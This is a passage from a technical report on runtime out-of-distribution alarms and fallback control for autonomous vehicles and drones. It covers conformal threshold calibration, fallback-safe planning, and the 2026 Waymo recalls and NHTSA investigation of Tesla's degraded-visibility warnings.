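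Such detectors can still be useful despite this objection. Engineers routinely use imperfect monitors, and a detector can help if it errs on different inputs from the network it monitors. But the safety case must count both the errors the detector catches and the correct detections it rejects. For SMIRK, that would mean a separate limit on how many correctly detected pedestrians the detector may reject, applied to each type of pedestrian as well as to the average. The 7% limit on all misses allowed the detector to reject thousands of images of one man and still pass.

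## Calibrated alarms and fallback control: a taxiing aircraft and a road vehicle

In most of the simulator studies, nothing slowed the car when the ensemble gave a warning, and SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver after an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed the alarm and the response together. Their main test vehicle is a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Under certain assumptions, they also prove a limit on the risk that a camera failure will endanger the vehicle.

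### Rain after twenty seconds

The aircraft taxis at a constant speed in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. A neural network takes each camera image and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centre line.

Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They then ran 20 simulations that began in clear weather, with rain starting at 20 seconds. The network's estimates were good until the rain began and badly wrong immediately afterwards. None of these aircraft had a fallback, and all 20 ran off the runway.

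The aircraft still had a correct speed reading from its internal sensors, but no reliable reading of position or direction, so it could brake but not steer back to the centre line. A safe response therefore had to work without the camera and begin before the aircraft had drifted too far.

### How much camera error is tolerable

Camera estimates are never exactly right, so an alarm on every error would stop the aircraft at once. Sinha and colleagues tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in direction, and call anything larger a perception fault. The controller has to keep the aircraft on the runway despite any error within these limits.

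As a simplified example, suppose the camera estimate puts the aircraft 2 metres to the right of the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The aircraft could actually be 3.3 metres to the right, which is 2.7 metres from the edge, and pointing 7 degrees to the right. It would then drift sideways by about 12 centimetres for every metre it moved forward, and reach the edge after 22 metres. To be safe, it has to travel slowly enough to stop within that distance.

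If the limit on position error were 3 metres, the aircraft would have only about 8 metres in which to stop, so it would have to taxi much more slowly. With a tighter limit it can taxi faster, but more estimates count as faults, which triggers the fallback more often. The designer has to make this trade-off before calibrating the alarm.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set as a set of safe states that the vehicle can stay in without the failed perception system. In symbols, a set $\mathcal{X}_R$ qualifies if

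$$f\bigl(x,\ \pi_R(g(x)),\ w\bigr)\in \mathcal{X}_R$$

for every state $x$ in the set and every possible disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind. Here $g(x)$ is what the remaining sensors measure, $\pi_R$ is a rule that chooses an action from those measurements, and $f$ gives the next state. For the aircraft, the recovery set contains the states in which it stands still on the runway. For a delivery drone, it might contain every landed position in an empty field.

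The vehicle also has to be able to reach the recovery set after the camera fails. The controller uses model predictive control, or MPC, which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. At every step it computes two plans:

- The normal plan continues the journey using the camera estimates.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that survive a camera failure. It must stay safe for every tolerable camera error and every disturbance within known limits.

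Both plans have to start with the same action, so when the aircraft carries it out, it also completes the first step of the stored fallback plan. If an alarm comes next, the remaining steps are still valid, and the controller stops using the camera and follows them.

Sinha and colleagues showed the difference this makes in a drone simulation, where they supplied a perfect alarm to test only the planning. The drone had to cross a strip of ground, such as a busy road, where landing was unsafe. The controller slowed the drone and kept a landing area on the near side within reach until it had found a safe path to one on the far side, then crossed. A simpler controller looked for a landing path only after the vision system had failed, and the drone came down in the unsafe strip.

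The fallback therefore sometimes slows the drone even on trips without an alarm, because the drone has to keep a landing area within reach. Neither coverage nor the false-alarm rate includes this slowdown.

### A threshold from nine faulty runs

The fallback is certain to work only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. The OOD score in the aircraft test is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, as in SelfOracle. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses only the ranks of scores in a calibration sample, so they do not have to assume that the score is good.

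Engineers first collect calibration runs in which they know the vehicle's true position. In each run, they find the first moment at which the camera error exceeds the tolerable limit and record the OOD score at that moment. Runs without a fault contribute no score. Suppose that nine runs contain a fault and give these scores:

12, 15, 18, 21, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34

When a new score $a$ arrives, the monitor computes

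$$q = \frac{(\text{number of calibration scores above } a) + 1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration scores, here nine. It raises an alarm if $q$ is at most $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk tolerance that the engineers have chosen. With $\delta = 0.2$, the cut-off for $q$ is 0.8. (The full method also has a random rule for ties.)

| New score | Calibration scores above it | $q$ | Alarm? |
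|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 | No |
| 14 | 8 | 0.9 | No |
| 16 | 7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 26 | 3 | 0.4 | Yes |

The threshold is effectively the second-lowest calibration score, 15. If a new run comes from the same source as the other nine, the score at its first fault is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks. The monitor misses the fault only if that score ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. An earlier alarm in the same run would also trigger the fallback in time, so the true rate of missed alarms may be lower.

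For any number of calibration scores, the proven limit is

$$P(\text{missed alarm}\mid\text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This gives 30% in the example. It is higher than 20% because it also has to cover values of $\delta$ that fall between two ranks.

Each figure is an average over all the sets of nine faulty runs that the engineers might have collected. With so few runs, the threshold depends on which ones they happened to collect. About 7% of such sets would give a threshold that misses more than 40% of faults.

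A lower limit on missed alarms requires data from more runs with a fault. Engineers need at least 20 such runs to guarantee at most 5% missed alarms, 100 for 1%, and 10,000 for 0.01%. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising an alarm all the time.

### Why each run supplies only one score

The rank argument requires independent samples. A single wet run can contain hundreds of frames with a perception fault, but they share the same rain, light and stretch of runway, so calibrating on all of them violates this requirement. If one run gives 500 scores of around 30 and another, in lighter rain, gives 500 scores of around 12, the engineers have 1,000 scores but only two examples of rain. A new run in a third kind of rain could give scores below all 1,000.

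The first fault may also look different from later ones. When rain has just begun, the image may still resemble a dry runway, and the OOD score may be lower than a minute later. A threshold based on all faulty frames would mostly reflect the later minutes and could be too high at the first fault, when the aircraft most needs the alarm.

Taking one score from each run avoids both problems. Separate runs can be independent even though frames within them are not. The monitor checks every frame while the aircraft is moving, but the proof depends only on the frame where the first fault occurs, because an alarm by then is enough to start the fallback.

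Although each run contributes only one score, engineers need the true position at every moment up to the first fault in order to find it. Sinha and colleagues say that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network did, but 100 runs and 40,000 images are not quite comparable. A simulator provides the true position automatically, while a car would need a separate, very accurate positioning system.

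### One hundred calibration runs and 900 tests

Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 calibration runs in a mix of weather. A supervisor with access to the true position triggered the fallback as soon as the camera error exceeded the limit, so they could collect examples of failure without letting the aircraft leave the runway. They then tested the alarm on 900 new runs drawn from the same mix.

The share of faults the alarm missed stayed below the proven limit at every risk tolerance tested. The false-alarm rate, defined as the rate of fallbacks in runs without a perception fault, was near zero for limits on missed alarms as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

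They also calculated that, without the fallback, over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would have ended in a failure. This is direct evidence that an alarm led to a safe fallback, which the earlier studies mostly lack. In the other stops, up to one in five, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. These are false alarms in the usual sense, but they do not count towards the near-zero rate because the camera error had exceeded the limit.

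The aircraft also cannot resume its journey after a fallback, because the method has no rule for returning to normal control. That is acceptable in an experiment that ends when the aircraft stops, but in a driverless taxi service, a few seconds of spray from a passing lorry could trigger the fallback and end the trip.

### What the guarantee assumes

The biggest limitation is that the calibration runs have to include the new conditions. Sinha and colleagues describe a team that knows it is moving to a different setting, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, and makes some trial runs there first. This is a sensible way to prepare for rain or snow, but it gives no guarantee for a hazard that nobody thought to include, which is often what people want OOD detection to catch.

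Future runs must also resemble the calibration runs. If they don't, the limit becomes

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the vehicle's state, the camera estimate and the OOD score at the first fault differ in distribution between calibration and use. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. If TV is 0.3, a limit of 10% becomes 40%. Engineers cannot read this number off a dashboard, and Sinha and colleagues write that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. A change in the weather is enough to raise it, even if every kind of weather was in the calibration set, because light rain may be common in one season and heavy snow in the next.

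Fallback control depends on some sensors still working, and engineers have to know which. For the aircraft on the runway, a correct speed reading was enough. A car braking in a bend also needs at least some measure of its turning. A blow that damages the camera may also damage other sensors.

The vehicle must also stay safe once it reaches the recovery set. An aircraft stopped on an empty runway does, but a car stopped in a live lane does not. To satisfy the definition on a motorway, a car would probably need a path to the hard shoulder at all times and a way to detect, without the failed camera, that the shoulder was clear. The mathematics allows for this, but the experiments included no other traffic.

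The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily. A monitor that raised an alarm in every frame would never miss a fault. The low false-alarm rate in the aircraft tests came from the autoencoder, whose scores evidently separated bad weather from good. The rate could be much higher with another detector or on another road.

Developers can instead use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) calibrated alarms for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. They used only successful runs, which are much easier to collect than failures, and set thresholds that limit the share of successful runs in which an alarm sounds. To avoid reacting to harmless novelty, the system raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the robot's possible next actions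 are also unusually scattered. The method doesn't limit missed alarms, because successful runs can't be used to estimate the scores that failures produce. Limiting both false and missed alarms would require both kinds of run, and if their scores overlapped a lot, no threshold could satisfy both limits.

### The Connected Dependability Cage: a second way of seeing

A car that can still detect obstacles after an alarm has more options than one that must brake without that information. The Connected Dependability Cage, an architecture developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, is meant to provide this ability. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a road vehicle with a learned perception system and a simpler one that uses no machine learning. The simpler system groups nearby lidar points into clusters and compares their shapes with fixed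 rules. A box of the right size counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

Two monitors check the learned system. The Anomaly Monitor scores camera images with networks such as autoencoders. When a scene looks unlike the training data, the monitor is supposed to switch the vehicle to the lidar rules so that it can continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. The Function Monitor compares the outputs of several perception networks within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor excludes networks that disagree with the majority from the vote. If the car cannot resolve a problem, a remote operator can take over, though remote staff can be overloaded, as happened during the San Francisco power failure of December 2025.

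Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one staged scene for each:

- For the Function Monitor, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled it a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box came within the safety zone, the monitor detected the conflict and the car made an emergency stop.
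- For the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car again made an emergency stop.

In both scenes a real vehicle responded to an alarm, which is rare in this literature, and stopping was the right thing to do. SMIRK's rule of not braking after an alarm would have been dangerous in the second scene.

Aslam and colleagues did not test the switch to the lidar rules, which they describe as "not yet validated". They also write that the evaluation was qualitative and that they tested each monitor separately. The abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing", but the paper reports no failure rates or false alarms. The voting was also of little use, because the car had only two perception networks, which cannot form a majority when they disagree.

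The untested fallback could also miss the person on the ground who caused the alarm. A standing pedestrian appears in lidar data as a rough cylinder, but someone lying down forms a low, wide cluster that might fit neither of the shapes in the paper's example. Better rules might solve this, such as treating any cluster above a certain height as an obstacle, whatever its shape, but they would also make the car stop more often for harmless objects.

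In a second phase, the researchers retrained the perception model with the recorded scene. The model then recognised the person lying down, and no alarm or emergency stop followed. They present this as evidence that the system can learn from its alarms, but the evidence is weak because the second encounter closely resembled the recording used for retraining. The person's safety now also depended on the ordinary planner stopping for a recognised pedestrian, and the paper doesn't report whether it did.

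### AESOP: keeping several fallbacks open

In the systems described so far, every alarm leads to much the same response, even if the strange object is harmless. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) adds a check between the alarm and the fallback. Its system, AESOP, uses foundation models, large networks such as language models that are trained on very broad data.

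A fairly small language model runs all the time. An object detector describes what the camera shows, and the model turns this description into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The OOD score measures how far the new embedding is from those of scenes in which the robot worked well. If the score exceeds the threshold, a larger language model receives the description and either lets the robot continue or selects one of several recovery areas.

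The larger model takes time to respond, and a moving robot may lose the chance to reach some recovery areas while it waits. The controller therefore plans a path to each area and keeps all the paths identical until the response is due. In a simulated drone delivery, Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the response. The drone slowed and descended along the shared path, and it could still reach either a car park or an open field afterwards.

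They ran 500 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the drone reached the area that the language model had selected:

| Planner | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Looks for a path only after the danger is detected | 15% |
| Fallback-safe control from 2023, with no allowance for the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% figure shows only that the drone could carry out the decision, not that the decision was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

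The delay is a serious problem for cars. The small model needed 0.028 seconds on the drone's computer. The larger models ran remotely and took longer than the 1.5 seconds assumed in the simulation, with averages of 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 for GPT-4. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 42 metres in 3.1 seconds and 250 metres in 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but the controller has to allow for slower-than-average answers. A car in traffic would often have to stop to keep its fallback options available for 19 seconds, although the purpose of consulting the language model was to avoid needless stops.

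The check did help on a real drone whose task was to land on a red box. The drone had never encountered a keyboard, so when one lay on the ground nearby, the fast detector raised an alarm. The language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. When another drone occupied the red box, the first drone diverted to a blue box.

AESOP's only camera test on road scenes covered the alarm but not the fallback. Sinha and colleagues used images from the CARLA driving simulator, with anomalies based on reported failures of self-driving systems, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes accepted.

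| Method | Anomalies caught | Normal scenes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
| CLIP image embedding | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| CLIP, without reference images from the anomaly routes | 99% | 57% | 0.71 |
| Mistral text embedding | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |

The Mahalanobis score did poorly, which is not surprising. A stop sign on a billboard looks like a stop sign, and it is abnormal because of its relation to the billboard. A text description can express that relation directly.

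However, the comparison favours the text method. Sinha and colleagues gave it the simulator's correct list of objects, while the Mahalanobis score relied on an object detector's processing of the image. They did this to imitate a system with reliable object detection, but an alarm matters most when object detection is unreliable. CLIP flagged more than half of the normal scenes when its reference images came only from routes without anomalous objects, because an unfamiliar street also triggered it.

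### FORTRESS: asking the slow questions in advance

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoid the wait by querying the large models before anything goes wrong. Their system, FORTRESS, is designed to find somewhere safe to go and a safe way of getting there. It relies on a separate monitor to detect the initial anomaly and raise the alarm.

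During normal operation, a model that processes images and text looks for places that match a written strategy, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. Another model lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS converts these phrases into embeddings and sets a threshold for each by comparing it with descriptions of safe scenes. When the alarm goes off, a planner searches for a path to one of the stored places and avoids any area whose description is too close to a danger.

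On the drone's computer, finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, only the safety checks, at 0.011 seconds each, and the path planner, at 1.28 seconds on average, still had to run. Ganai and colleagues describe this as real time, which is reasonable for a drone that can hover. At 30 miles an hour, a car would cover about 17 metres before it had a plan, so it would need something safe to do in the meantime. During a 5.8-second search for places to stop, it would cover 78 metres and might already have passed the shoulder that the model picked.

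Ganai and colleagues tested how well the embeddings separated dangerous descriptions from safe ones. Two of the test sets contained invented text about boats and road vehicles, and the third came from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They compared the embeddings with reasoning models that judged each description as it arrived. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| Method | Boat text | Vehicle text | Legged robot |
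|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The paper claims that FORTRESS is more accurate than direct questioning. That holds if one picks the best embedding model for each set, but none of the three models beat o3-mini on all the sets. A developer would need labelled examples of danger in the new setting to know which model to pick. The speed of the embeddings is a clearer advantage than their accuracy.

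In CARLA, FORTRESS found safe paths more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous areas on its way to the recovery area. Although CARLA is a driving simulator, the vehicle in this test was a drone that flew over the streets and landed on roofs. A real drone also landed using FORTRESS. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work, although cars routinely encounter both.

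### Mostly aircraft and drones

| System | Where researchers tested the alarm | What carried out the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback-safe control | Simulated aircraft | Simulated aircraft and drone |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park | The same car, by emergency stop only |
| AESOP | Text, CARLA road images, simulated and real drones | Simulated and real drones |
| FORTRESS | Uses a separate alarm | Simulated and real drones |

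The aircraft experiment has the strongest statistics and the car-park tests are the closest to road driving, but none of these systems has carried out a fallback on a public road. A drone can often hover, climb away or land on an empty roof, and the aircraft had the runway to itself. A car usually has other vehicles behind and beside it, whose drivers don't know its perception has failed. The proof for the aircraft would apply to a car only if the recovery set accounted for those drivers.

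## Closed freeways, floods and low visibility: hazards that vehicles on the road did not act on

In 2026, vehicles on American roads encountered several of the hazards that researchers use as examples of unfamiliar input. Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo entered closed freeway lanes, and one drove into flood water. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera image.

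Waymo and Tesla have not published which detectors or thresholds they use, so these events do not test the Mahalanobis score or ensembles. But the regulator's files often show whether a vehicle detected the hazard and what it did next, which few of the laboratory studies covered.

### Past the signs in Phoenix, between the cones in the Bay Area

Waymo described the freeway events in its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. It also calls the construction zones "pre-planned", so an up-to-date list of closures could in principle have kept the cars away without help from a camera.

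A safety committee at Waymo began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Waymo does not say how extensive the restriction was or when it ended, but on 18 May seven of its cars on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

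SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduces a passenger's account of what appears to be one of these trips. He wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. His video is mostly audio, so the details are hard to check. SFist knew of no deaths or injuries from Waymo's freeway service.

These 13 events are a minimum, because Waymo writes that the committee acted on "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver.

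Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a car that drives dangerously through a construction zone without crashing does not appear in them. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that NHTSA's data contained only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways at the time of the recall, none of which involved a construction zone.

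### Two causes of the same manoeuvre

Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Only the first is a detection failure, and Waymo does not say which of the seven events it applies to. The field for a description of the cause is empty.

A simplified planner shows why the difference matters. Suppose it has to choose between staying in its lane, near some hazard, and moving through the cones into the next lane. It moves over when

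$$p\,C_{\text{zone}} < C_{\text{hazard}}$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, $C_{\text{zone}}$ is the penalty it assigns to driving in a closed lane, and $C_{\text{hazard}}$ is the penalty for staying where it is. The numbers below are made up, with $C_{\text{hazard}}$ set at 10.

| Planner | $p$ | $C_{\text{zone}}$ | Product | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
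| Does not recognise the zone | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Enters the closed lane |
| Recognises it but gives it low priority | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | Enters the closed lane |
| Recognises it and gives it high priority | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | Stays out |

The two failures look the same from outside the car. But a perfect detector would not help the planner that gives the zone low priority, because the product is only 8 even with $p = 1$. Raising the penalty could help the planner that fails to recognise the zone, but the penalty would have to exceed 200, and the slightest sign of a closure would then stop the car from moving over.

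An OOD alarm could have helped only where recognition failed, and perhaps not even then, because road works consist largely of familiar objects. Waymo does not name the other hazards its cars were avoiding. If some were harmless objects that the software mistook for obstacles, a more sensitive detector would have made matters worse by causing more swerves through the cones.

Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June. The amended version of 2 July lists changes that address both causes. The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote staff more scope to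 help a car that has entered one.

Using a low threshold to slow the car on mere suspicion is sensible, because a false alarm then reduces its speed instead of stopping it in a live lane. Designers can therefore tolerate more false alarms. On a freeway, however, a car travelling much more slowly than the traffic around it is itself a hazard.

### Ten weeks without public freeway rides

Waymo kept its cars off freeways until the new software was ready. Riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami could still travel around the city but could not take freeways, including to the airport, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026).

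Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction of 19 May. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, 71 days after the restriction, at first only in Phoenix and only for customers who had joined an "interest list", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo presumably spent the month in between testing without public riders.

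The problem came back about nine weeks later. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, summarises Waymo's later filing with NHTSA. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to correctly recognise freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. The company added more restrictions over the next two days.

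California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that no collisions or injuries had occurred and that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which was the whole driverless fleet according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

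Waymo reported 13 entries over about five weeks in the spring and 11 over about six weeks in the autumn. These counts alone don't show whether the June software reduced the rate of entries, because these accounts don't say how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period or how many closures they passed. The autumn events do show that the software had not made entries rare enough for Waymo or the regulator to accept.

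### Flood water in San Antonio

The flood case differs because the car detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WDBO.

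Waymo describes the defect in the same terms, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Lowering the detection threshold would not have changed this, because the cars had already detected the flooding and the fault was in how they responded.

The car could probably have stopped if it had detected the water early enough. A car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 3.6 seconds, over 32 metres. Waymo does not say how far the car was from the water when it detected it.

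Slowing down is a reasonable response to most water on a road. Shallow water is common after rain, its depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stopped at every puddle would lose a lot of operational coverage in a wet month. Slowing down also gives the software time to get a better view. But this helps only if the car stops when uncertainty is still high at the water's edge, because even a slow car can float in deep, moving water.

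As with SMIRK, the right limit depends on how bad each kind of error is. If entering deep water is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop once the probability of deep water exceeds about one in 500. A designer who treats "potentially untraversable" as a weak warning that needs only a weak response will probably set that limit much too high.

Waymo's second recall of November 2026 also concerned a hazard that a car had detected, at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised the officer's signal to stop and stopped. Vehicles crossing the junction then blocked its view of the officer, and the software did not retain the instruction. When those vehicles had passed, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of its sight. Waymo finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

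A detector that scores one frame at a time would be of little use here. With the officer out of view, the junction may have looked ordinary, and the reason not to move had appeared several seconds earlier.

### Leaving a road or a kind of weather

Waymo's interim remedy for floods, like its remedy for freeways, was to restrict when and where its cars drove. On the day of the accident, all 3,791 vehicles in the recall received weather-related controls and map changes that excluded more of the times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May, and NHTSA required it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

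Public information could have supported such a restriction before the accident. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that the San Antonio area had two flash flood warnings on 20 April. A rule that kept driverless cars off roads with speed limits of 40 mph or more during such a warning would probably have prevented this trip. It would also have closed many dry roads to them, since a warning covers a wide area and most streets within it do not flood.

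Withdrawing from a class of roads or a type of weather works like a very coarse threshold. A freeway ban in effect gives every freeway the same score, above the threshold. Because it treats open and closed freeways alike, the ban avoids every closed freeway but also rules out every freeway trip.

Suppose a fleet plans 100,000 freeway trips, and in 13 of them a car would enter a closed lane. The detector in the table catches 80% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips.

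| Rule | Freeway trips lost or interrupted | Entries prevented | Trips lost per entry prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeways | 100,000 | 13 | about 7,700 |
| Detector | about 1,010 | about 10 | about 100 |

The detector looks far better, but the comparison leaves out what happens to each trip. A trip banned from the freeway can still take place on ordinary streets, where it takes longer and involves more pedestrians and junctions. An alarm on the freeway interrupts a trip at high speed, and the car then needs somewhere to stop. Stopping from 65 mph with the same firm braking takes almost six seconds and 84 metres.

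The ban also requires much less evidence, because a developer only has to show that the car can correctly identify the road it is on. The 80% and the 1% in the table would have to hold even for closures that nobody has photographed yet. This is presumably why Waymo could impose its flood restrictions within a day but needed about four weeks from the May freeway restriction to the first new software.

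On 6 November, Waymo restricted its freeway driving, without stopping it entirely, to reduce the chance of a car entering a closed lane. This preserved more of the service than a full withdrawal would have, but three days later three cars entered a construction zone, the kind of incident the restrictions were meant to make less likely. By the end of the following week, Waymo had taken its cars off all American freeways.

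Another weakness of withdrawing service this way is that it happens late. Waymo withdrew from freeways and flood-prone roads only after its cars had driven into closed lanes and deep water. An operator has to recognise which roads or conditions belong together before it can exclude them. When a hazard fits no existing category, such as an officer hidden by passing traffic, the operator has no obvious set of roads or conditions to exclude.

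### Tesla's warning of a degraded camera view

The Tesla investigation is the closest to OOD detection because it concerns a system meant to detect when perception has become unreliable. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies only on cameras to steer and brake, and it requires a driver to watch the road and take over when needed. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

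NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred", which was too late to be useful. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

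Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version. The agency thinks the crash count may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search.

These findings are still only concerns, and they come from nine selected crashes. The crashes cannot be used to estimate how often the system gives a timely warning, because they leave out drives on which a driver took over and nothing happened. Estimating the rate of missed alarms would require a count of all the times the cameras were badly impaired.

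Late alerts are especially harmful in fog. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph and the fog hides everything more than 100 metres away. A driver who needs two seconds to react covers 58 metres before braking, and firm braking takes another 84, so the car needs 142 metres to stop. An alert that comes when a stationary car emerges from the fog is too late. To be useful, the system has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible. The detector of Schmidt and colleagues mostly missed light fog in their tests on street images.

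### The alert, the driver and the threshold

FSD's fallback is the driver, so a warning helps only if the driver notices it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, though no less frequent, and makes a driver who has looked away more likely to miss a correct one.

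On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares that closed a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far suggests that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is true, no visual alert could have worked as a fallback.

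Tesla also lacks the coarse threshold that Waymo used as a fallback. In a post quoted in the letter, Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". A company that excludes dense fog can use a forecast or a visibility sensor to keep its cars out of it. Without such a limit, safety in fog depends on the degradation detector and the driver.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the same trade-off as the detector experiments. The agency asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for counts of true and false positives and negatives for two components it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how large their training sets are and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. The wording suggests, but does not confirm, that these components are trained classifiers, which would make them more like the failure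 predictor of Zimmermann and colleagues than a Mahalanobis score.

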